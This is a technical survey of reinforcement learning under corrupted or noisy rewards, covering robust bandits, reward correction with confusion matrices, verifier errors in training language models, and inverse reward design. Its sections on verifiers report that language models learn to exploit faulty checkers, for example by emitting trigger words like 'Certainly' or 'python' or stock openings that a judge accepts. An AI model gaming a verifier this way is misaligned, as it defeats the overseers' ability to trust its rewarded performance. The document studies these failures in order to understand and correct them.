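Di and Gu replace these weights with ones that depend on a "radius" assigned to each action, which limits how far a single reading can move an estimate. They also give the agent an incentive that offsets the remaining bias. Up to logarithms, their regret bound for a general set of actions is

k√T + kC

The best earlier bound, from *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, was √(k³T) + kC. With 25 features and a million rounds, the new bound reduces the first term from 125,000 to 25,000. The corruption term, kC, is the same in both bounds and matches a known lower bound. It is 2,500 for C = 100 and 250,000 for C = 10,000.

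The algorithm requires C as an input. For a continuous set of actions, it also works through a list whose length grows exponentially with k, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### From one state to many

The term kC is added to the regret, which is much better than multiplying the regret by it. Di and Gu recount that the first robust algorithm for bandits with K separate arms, from 2018, multiplied the regret by a factor of order KC, whereas a 2019 algorithm only added a term of that order. With ten arms, C = 100 and a million rounds, the regret without corruption is about 3,000. Adding KC = 1,000 makes it about 4,000, while multiplying by 1,000 makes it about three million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose.

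Researchers want the same additive form for full reinforcement learning, where an adversary may also tamper with transitions. In an episodic problem, the agent acts for H steps and then starts again. If each reward is between 0 and 1, sending the agent to the wrong state once changes the return it observes in that episode by at most H. Designers can therefore count each corrupted transition as at most H toward the total error. With ten-step episodes, 50 corrupted transitions and a total reward error of 200 add up to a total error of at most 700.

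Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, consider a task that continues indefinitely and limit how often rewards are corrupted instead of the total error. Each step's reward is corrupted with probability p, where p is below one half, and a corrupted reward can be arbitrarily large. No finite error budget would cover this case, because the total error can be arbitrarily large even in a short run.

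Their method changes how Q-learning uses rewards:

1. The agent stores all the rewards it has observed for each pair of state and action.
2. It uses half of them to set an upper and a lower cut-off, and averages those in the other half that fall between the cut-offs.
3. If this average is implausibly large, it uses 0 instead. The limit for "implausible" tightens as data accumulate.
4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with the result.

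The error in the estimated long-run values shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as in ordinary Q-learning, until it reaches a floor of order

σ√p / (λ(1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount factor, not the information gain, σ bounds the spread of the true rewards, and λ is the share of time the agent spends on its least-visited pair. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can get its error below about σ√p/(1 − γ). They call their rate near-optimal, and it is in p, σ and γ, but it also includes a factor of 1/λ, which can be large. Suppose 1 percent of rewards are corrupt, σ = 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent divides its time equally among 100 pairs. The lower bound is then about 1 and the upper bound about 100, although no value can exceed 10 if rewards are at most 1. It remains open whether the algorithm is that much worse than the ideal or the proof is loose.

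If the true rewards have no noise, the floor disappears. Most observed rewards for each state-action pair are then exactly right, so after enough visits the agent can recover the true reward by taking their median. In simulations on small standard tasks, including FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi, Maity and Mitra found that ordinary Q-learning made significant errors, while their versions of it came close to the correct values. Transitions were uncorrupted throughout, and Maity and Mitra leave corrupted ones to future work.

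Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study an objective common in the training of language models. The agent earns its reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a known way of behaving that the designers choose in advance. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a number η. A small η keeps the agent close to the reference policy. The best policy has a simple form:

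probability of an action ∝ its probability under the reference policy × exp(η × its reward)

Suppose the best function in the agent's class is wrong by at most ε. For bandits, the regret from this error is then of order ηTε², whereas the other bounds are linear in ε. With η = 1, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is about 100, compared with 10,000 under Maran and Szepesvári's bound. With the penalty, a small error shifts the action probabilities only a little, and a small shift near the optimum adds very little regret. Without it, the same error can make the agent switch completely from the best action to a slightly worse one.

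The two figures measure different things, though, because Hong and colleagues calculate regret using the penalised objective. An agent that stays near a poor reference policy can have little regret by this measure and still earn little true reward. For episodes of H steps, the term grows to ηH³Tε², where T is now the number of episodes. With H = 10, it is 100,000 over a million episodes, or 0.1 per episode. The guarantee assumes that reward noise has no extreme values, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a KL penalty alone may fail when such values occur. Their main text contains no experiments.

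### Errors that never stop

All the budget guarantees depend on the errors stopping, or at least becoming rare. If nobody repairs the stuck sensor on arm 3, every pull adds 8 to the total error. An agent that stays there for T rounds needs a budget C of 8T, but its regret is only 2T. A regret bound that adds C is therefore at least four times the actual regret, too loose to be useful.

A smaller budget wouldn't make the agent treat the reading as suspect either. If the designers set C to 800, Robust Zooming's allowance for corruption is 8 after 100 pulls, enough to cover the whole error. After 8,000 pulls the allowance is 0.1, although the average reading is still 9. The agent becomes increasingly confident in a false reading because its calculation assumes that the adversary has run out of budget.

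The table gives the bounds when every reading may be wrong by up to ε, so that C = εT. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per round. The table omits constants, logarithms and the loss due to learning.

| Setting | Bound on regret per round | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bandit, zooming dimension 1 (Kang and colleagues) | √ε | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Kernel bandit, information gain 100 (Bogunovic and Krause) | 10ε | 0.10 | 2.5 |
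| Kernel bandit with local fits (Maran and Szepesvári) | ε | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Linear bandit, 25 features (Di and Gu) | 25ε | 0.25 | 6.25 |

Some of these guarantees are still useful when the error is small everywhere, even though it never stops. But the boat race and shower examples, which led Everitt and colleagues to reject a uniform limit, require an ε close to 1. At ε = 1, every bound in the table is at least 1.

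The KL penalty only partly avoids this. If R-hat is always within ε of R, the optimal policy for R-hat loses at most ηε²/2 per round in the penalised objective. With ε = 1 and η = 10, this bound is 5, which is too loose to be useful. With η = 0.1 it is 0.05, but mainly because the agent can hardly respond to any reward, since no action can be more than about 11 percent likelier than under the reference policy.

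A limit on the share of false readings fails in the same way. Maity and Mitra's method works because each reading has the same chance of being corrupt, so in every state the correct readings eventually outnumber the false ones. In the cell with the stuck sensor, every reading is a false 9, so the median is 9 no matter how many readings the robot takes. If the robot spends 1 percent of its time there, only 1 percent of the readings over the whole run are false, but the method's assumption is still violated.

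With a strong adversary, only the errors the agent actually meets count towards the budget C, so a robot that stays out of the shower uses up none of it. But the designers have to choose C before they know where the robot will go, and a reward-maximising robot goes where the readings are highest. They can promise a small C only if they have some other reason to expect the robot to stay out of the shower.

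An error budget suits errors that take effort to produce or that someone will eventually notice. Kang and colleagues and Di and Gu mention click fraud and fake reviews, where each false signal takes some effort. A budget also suits a sensor that fails for an afternoon. It does not suit a bug in a scoring program, which gives the agent reward every time the agent exploits it, or a human rater who misjudges one answer in ten throughout training, because those errors add up without limit. If the designers know how often the rater is wrong, however, they can correct for it on average.

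## Assuming random errors with known rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) shows how an agent can correct for random errors, such as the human rater's, when rewards take a limited number of values and the error rates are known.

### The confusion matrix

In this model, each true reward value has a fixed probability of being observed as each possible value, and the confusion matrix lists these probabilities. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a checker that mislabels 20 percent of successes as failures and 10 percent of failures as successes.

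| | Observed reward 1 | Observed reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True reward 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Let e₁ be the false-negative rate (the share of successes that the checker rejects) and e₀ the false-positive rate (the share of failures that it accepts). Here e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. Under this model, the rates are the same in every state and each reading is drawn independently, so the stuck sensor does not fit.

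Wang and colleagues note that their results do not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, because the paper restricts how errors arise. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mirror of a world with an accurate sensor is one where both error rates are 1. An agent that knows the rates can tell these two worlds apart.

### Deriving the corrected reward

The agent replaces each reading with a corrected value, x₁ when it observes 1 and x₀ when it observes 0. The average corrected value should equal the true reward, whichever that is:

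(1 − e₁)x₁ + e₁x₀ = 1, when the true reward is 1

e₀x₁ + (1 − e₀)x₀ = 0, when the true reward is 0

The second equation gives x₀ = −e₀x₁/(1 − e₀). Substituting this into the first gives x₁ = (1 − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁), and then x₀ = −e₀/(1 − e₀ − e₁). A single formula covers both:

corrected reward = (R-hat − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With the rates above, the denominator is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a true success and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a true failure, so it is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions on its learning rate.

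With more than two reward values, each value has its own equation, and the equations have a unique solution if the confusion matrix is invertible. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat the midpoint of each interval as a reward value.

### When noise leaves the best policy unchanged

The same probabilities give the average reading for any true reward:

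average observed reward = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true reward

In the example this is 0.1 + 0.7R, a shift plus a positive rescaling. Over an episode of ten steps, every policy's average observed return is 1 plus 0.7 times its true return, so the policies' ranking stays the same. An agent that ignored the errors would still find the best policy, given enough data. If the two error rates sum to 1, the readings contain no information about the true reward. If they sum to more than 1, the rescaling is negative and the ranking reverses.

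The shift matters when the agent can affect the length of an episode. Suppose reaching an exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the episode otherwise ends after 20 steps. A robot that reaches the exit on its fifth step has a true return of 1 and an average observed return of 5 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.2. A robot that wanders for all 20 steps has a true return of 0 but an average observed return of 2, because it collects more false successes. A robot trained on the readings would therefore learn to avoid the exit. The corrected rewards have no shift, so the two robots' average returns match their true returns of 1 and 0.

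With three or more reward values, noise can change the best policy even when all episodes are equally long. In the three-cell gridworld, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, suppose the sensor reads 40 percent of the 3s as 1 and 40 percent of the 2s as 3. The average reading is then 2.2 in cell 1 and 2.4 in cell 2, so an agent that follows the averages settles in the wrong cell. Solving the three equations gives corrected values of 4.33 for an observed 3, 0.44 for an observed 2 and 1 for an observed 1, which bring the averages back to 3, 2 and 1. The corrected value for a reading of 2 is lower than for a reading of 1, which is often a misread 3.

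### What the correction does to variance

The corrected values in the two-value example are 1.43 apart instead of 1, so their variance is about twice that of the readings. The variance grows without limit as the sum of the error rates approaches 1. Wang and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)² in the two-value case. This factor is about 2 in the example and would be 100 if both rates were 45 percent.

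When the reward has only two values, the variance comes from the noise, and the correction only rescales it. Before correction, successes and failures differ by 0.7 on average, and a success's reading has a standard deviation of 0.4. After correction, the figures are 1 and 0.57, which is the same ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the corrected reward with the uncorrected one if the variance is a problem, but this brings back some bias.

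### Estimating the rates

Designers often don't know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated readings, much as crowd workers can be graded by comparing their answers. For each state-action pair, the agent treats an aggregate of the readings, such as the most common one, as the true reward. It then counts how often individual readings differ from that aggregate. With a false-negative rate of 20 percent, the most common of nine readings is wrong for about 2 percent of successes.

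Estimating the error rate from disagreement among repeated readings works only if the true reward for each state-action pair is always the same. A cell that gives a reward of 1 on 80 percent of visits produces the same readings as one that always gives 1 but has a sensor that misreads 20 percent of the time. The method also fails for a stuck sensor, because its readings all agree and the agent would estimate an error rate of zero.

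In tests on five Atari games, rewards corrected using estimated error rates raised PPO's average score by 84.6 percent at an error rate of 10 percent and by 80.8 percent at 30 percent. Atari games vary in length, so removing the shift may account for part of the gain. In some cases the agent did better than one trained on true rewards, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that the leftover noise made it explore more.

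### The distributional reward critic

Counting readings separately for each state wastes information, because similar states often have similar rewards. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) train a neural network, the critic, to predict the distribution of readings given the state, action and next state.

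The method divides the range of rewards into equal intervals. The noise moves a reward from one interval to another with probabilities given by a confusion matrix, but keeps its position within the interval. If the intervals are 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, a true reward of 0.4 may appear as 1.4 or 2.4. When the agent observes 2.4 and the critic assigns the highest probability to the lowest interval, the method subtracts 2 and recovers 0.4 exactly.

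The critic's training penalises a wrong prediction more if it is many intervals away from the reading. Without this weighting, the critic tends to assign a rare high reward to whichever interval has been most common so far, and the agent is slow to learn that it has found something better.

The full method also infers how many intervals the noise uses by training several critics with different numbers of intervals. A critic's prediction loss rises with its number of intervals until that number matches the noise's, then levels off. The method locates this point by a vote among the critics.

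The method can handle noise that changes the best policy. In the gridworld with misread 3s and 2s, the most common reading is still correct in every cell, so the critic would recover 3, 2 and 1 without being told the error rates. But if the sensor read 60 percent of the 3s as 1, the critic would output 1 for those cells, while inverting a known confusion matrix would still give 3. The critic doesn't need to know the rates, but it assumes that the true reward is the most common reading.

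Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 48 combinations of tasks and perturbations of this kind. Their methods achieved at least 95 percent of the best return in 44 of them, and the best alternative did so in 11. These tests used noise from the class the critic was designed for. Under other continuous noise, the critic roughly matched existing methods that rely on stronger assumptions.

### Verifiers for language models

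Companies use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to reason. The model answers a question, and a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. For mathematics the verifier may compare the final answer with a reference, for code it may run tests, and for other subjects it may be another language model. Each answer gets one reward at the end, so the problem with variable-length episodes does not arise.

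*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics accept almost no wrong answers, but on average they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct ones, often because of notation. Language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers instead. When given only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of a solution, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 66.8 percent of the time and GPT-o1 accepted it 6 percent of the time.

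Designers need to check what a reported error rate is a share of before putting it into a formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 38 percent of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This is a share of rejected answers, while e₁ is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, 38 percent corresponds to an e₁ of 61 percent when half of all answers are correct, and 15 percent when four in five are.

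Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one question. To calculate each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

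Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do to this process. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards and k a constant for the learning rate. In a simplified model, p changes at the rate

−k × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ, where J = 1 − e₀ − e₁

J is the same factor that rescales the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear and noise mainly affects how long that takes. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with artificial noise and found the predicted boundary at J = 0. When training time is limited, the mix of false negatives and false positives also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false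 positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues adapt the correction to language models in two ways. The backward correction uses the formula derived above, so it needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only e₁. It replaces advantages with a weight of e₁ for each accepted answer and e₁ − 1 for each rejected one.

With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and, on average, has no direct effect on correct ones. Since the probabilities add up to 1, correct answers become more likely.

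Correcting the rewards before GRPO normalises them would have no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift and rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation. But under their noise model, even uncorrected rewards push the policy in the right direction on average, with 0.7 times the strength. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Some of the correction's benefit may therefore come from bypassing GRPO's normalisation rather than from knowing the error rates.

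Cai and colleagues estimate e₁ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV overturns 10 of 60 sampled rejections. That rate implies 100 false negatives among all 600 rejections, so the estimate of e₁ is 100/(400 + 100), or 20 percent. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that every answer the checker accepted is correct.

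They trained four models on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems. With artificial noise at the rates used above, both corrections performed almost as well as training on clean rewards for the Qwen and Llama models. The next table shows results with real verifiers, as the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt across six math benchmarks. In the "appeals" row, TinyV rechecks rejected answers, with no further correction.

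| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

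The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepts some wrong answers.

The forward correction's results changed little when Cai and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong false-negative rate, but the backward correction's results got worse when they overestimated the rates. They also tried noise that depended on the answer's format, with a false-negative rate of 5 percent for some formats and 45 percent for others. Trained with this noise, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.9 with the forward correction and 31.2 with the backward one. Without correction it averaged 17.6, which was lower than before training.

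### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction with errors in the reference answers, and it did not help. A wrong reference rejects every correct answer to its question and accepts one particular wrong answer, however often the model tries. The wrong references in this test were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself made on DeepScaleR, so training rewarded errors the model already tended to make.

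Earlier studies had trained on this dataset and concluded that models could learn from entirely incorrect references. Zhu and Kang rechecked it and found that at least 16 percent of the "incorrect" references were right. After they removed those, models trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than models trained on clean data, and about the same as models rewarded only for putting their answer in a box. When half the references were wrong, the forward correction and four other modifications to GRPO did about as well as plain GRPO, more than 3 points below training on clean data.

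They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled exercises in translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion with a different kind of noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and validated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. With a set probability, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of answers to one problem, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

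Without noise, the score late in training was 0.890. With noise rates from 5 to 20 percent, the scores were within 0.01 of that, and at 30 percent the score was 0.02 lower. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent. The confidence intervals are wide, and at 20 percent noise the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general threshold.

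Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error, because it changes the sign of every advantage in the group but not its size. At a noise rate of 20 percent, the average policy gradient therefore keeps its direction and 60 percent of its strength. Errors in individual answers can change how the answers in a group are ranked, and they did more damage than group reversals when both occurred at a rate of 10 percent. The table gives each run's best validation score.

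| What the noise reverses together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for every answer in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of these settings had only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues also tested two settings, with one run each, in which they replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted their results. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters but 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results. With the smaller judge, the observed reward kept rising while the true score fell.

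Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 percent of questions reversed, close to its 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the evidence for robustness may not generalise well to other models.

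### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a verifier that had one deliberate fault. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved at the first attempt.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
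|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models solved 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory predicts, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when half of its correct answers were rejected. Systematically rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered the rejections. Systematically accepting wrong answers held the models back or destroyed their ability to solve the problems.

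The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly put it before normal arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive.

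How often a rewarded phrase appears at the start also matters. The phrase "reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8 percent of OLMo's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it left the model with a score of 0.02 out of 1. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9 percent of answers. The model stopped using that phrase before learning to exploit it, and scored 0.89.

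No correction based on fixed rates can repair this kind of error. If 5 percent of wrong answers contain the trigger at first, e₀ is 5 percent. Once every answer contains it, e₀ is 100 percent, J is zero and all answers get the same reward. Updating the two estimated rates during training would not help either. As long as they add up to less than 1, an accepted answer gets a higher corrected reward than a rejected one, so an answer with the trigger always gets the highest reward available. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

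A low error rate before training also does little to ensure good results. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, then made it reject those on one side. The stricter verifier made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Making an exploit unreliable did help, as the models did not learn to exploit a verifier that accepted "python" answers only half the time.

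These faults were artificial, and real ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at code tests that let some wrong programs through. Training did not increase the share of such programs in any of the three model families tested, although close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. Language-model judges have done worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge accepted stock openings and 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

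*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of this evidence: either training is robust to false positives and any exploits come from the original model, or training amplifies exploits. It reports that a model's use of the same parameters for every question can both suppress and amplify exploits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) distinguishes noise, which dilutes the signal, from a verifier's bias towards accepting, which a policy can exploit.

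Designers cannot reliably tell from the training rewards which case they are in. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that an algorithm's observations during such training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. As with the mirror worlds, a model that exploits the verifier and one that has learned to answer correctly can produce the same record of rewards.

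## Inferring the true reward from the reward a designer wrote

A reward signal can be modelled as the true reward corrupted at some error rate. When a person writes the reward, the agent can also assume that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer the true reward from the written one by using this assumption as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, alongside a separate prior on the true reward. They call this inverse reward design (IRD). In their lava example, the engineer never considered lava, so her reward is evidence only about grass and dirt.

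### The likelihood and the posterior

The true reward of a route is assumed to be a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w be the true weights, w-hat the weights the designer wrote, and M the training environment. Let φ(w-hat) be the average feature counts of a robot that follows w-hat in M. The likelihood is

P(w-hat | w, M) = exp(β × w·φ(w-hat)) / Z(w)

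The product w·φ(w-hat) is the true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β measures the designer's competence. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she almost always writes one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w-hat, M) ∝ P(w-hat | w, M) × P(w)

Suppose the robot can reach its target over four cells of grass or six cells of dirt. Each dirt cell has a weight of −1, which fixes the scale. The designer writes −3 for grass and leaves lava at 0. The robot takes the dirt route because it scores −6 and the grass route scores −12.

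Suppose also that the true grass weight is either −3 or −1, with equal probability. The designer could have written either value, combined with a lava weight of 0 or −10, which gives four possible rewards. Two of them send the robot over dirt and two send it over grass. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| | True grass weight −3 | True grass weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the dirt route | −6 | −6 |
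| True reward of the grass route | −12 | −4 |
| Numerator | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Z(w) | 0.0050 | 0.0416 |
| Likelihood | 0.499 | 0.060 |
| Posterior | 89% | 11% |

The numerators are equal, so all the information about grass comes from Z(w). If the penalty for grass were only 1 per cell, the designer could have got a better result by writing a reward that sent the robot over the grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to everyday language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all".

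No route on this map crosses lava, so lava's weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The likelihood therefore does not depend on lava's weight. If the prior treats the weights of grass and lava as independent, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as its prior.

### Approximating Z(w)

In realistic problems the designer could have written infinitely many rewards, and each one adds a term to Z(w) that requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations of Z(w).

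One draws a limited number of rewards at random, finds the behaviour that each produces in the training environment, and sums over those behaviours. The paper reports that adding the candidate w to the sampled rewards helped. It omits the exponential from this extra term, presumably by mistake.

The other sums over routes instead of rewards:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over routes of exp(w·φ(route)))^β

This approximation comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out what the written reward would make it do in training, treats that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs IRL. In the example, the result matches the exact posterior at β = 1. At β = 2, it gives the grass weight of −3 a probability of 98.6 percent, compared with the exact 98.2 percent.

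Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features of every route in training changes neither the exact posterior nor this approximation. A candidate reward therefore does not become more probable by scoring every route higher by the same amount.

### Planning for the worst sample

The robot is now given a map with lava. A short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a long route crosses eight dirt cells. Under the written reward, the short route scores −3 and the long route −8, so a robot that maximizes it drives through the lava. The long route is better if lava's true weight is below −5.

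A robot that maximises average reward over the posterior ignores its uncertainty, because this is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava's average weight is 0, the robot drives through lava however wide the prior is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot draws several samples of the weights from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward across those samples is highest. The table shows the result for several normal priors on lava's weight.

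| Prior mean | Standard deviation | Route using average weights | Chance of going round, 20 samples | Chance of going round, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Through lava | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 2 | Through lava | 12% | 71% |
| 0 | 1 | Through lava | Under 0.001% | Under 0.01% |
| −10 | 1 | Round | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A narrow prior centred on a harmless value removes the protection, and the written reward cannot correct the prior. In the second row, the robot's safety depends mostly on how many samples it draws, a number that a programmer might choose for speed.

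A wide prior also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids lava in case it is terrible will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

They also compare taking the worst sample for a whole route with taking it separately for each step, which is more cautious. Suppose lava is worth 10 and ice −10 in one sample, and the reverse in another. A route with one cell of each scores 0 in both samples, but taking the minimum at each step gives −20. The stepwise version was substantially more robust in their preliminary tests. They suggest this is because the whole-route version needs a single sample in which every dangerous terrain is bad.

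Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour is assigned zero reward. If the features of one route are all set to zero, the robot takes that route unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward function. If the starting state is the zero point, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the average feature counts from training as the zero point worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

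### The Lavaland experiments

The first tests of IRD used gridworlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appears in training.
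- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree on every terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot sees 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The written reward is a linear regression on 1,000 examples, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- **Classifier.** A program first labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the written reward applies the same three values to its output.

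The paper shows the results as bar charts, without exact figures in the text. The IRD robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one in the two versions with terrain features, and raw observations gave essentially the same result. The classifier version was much harder for every method because, on a map with several lava cells, the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one as the target.

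These experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about whether real designers fit the model, because no person wrote any of the rewards. In the first two versions, the program chose the written reward at random.

### One reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. In their method, independent reward design, the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them:

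P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w-hat₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w-hat_N | w, M_N)

The formula assumes that, given the true reward, each written reward depends only on the environment it was written for. Suppose the designer also writes a reward for the map with lava, and it sends the robot around the lava. Suppose too that lava's true weight was equally likely beforehand to be 0 or −10, and that half the rewards she could have written send the robot around the lava and half send it through. The probability that the weight is −10 then rises from 50 to 99.3 percent.

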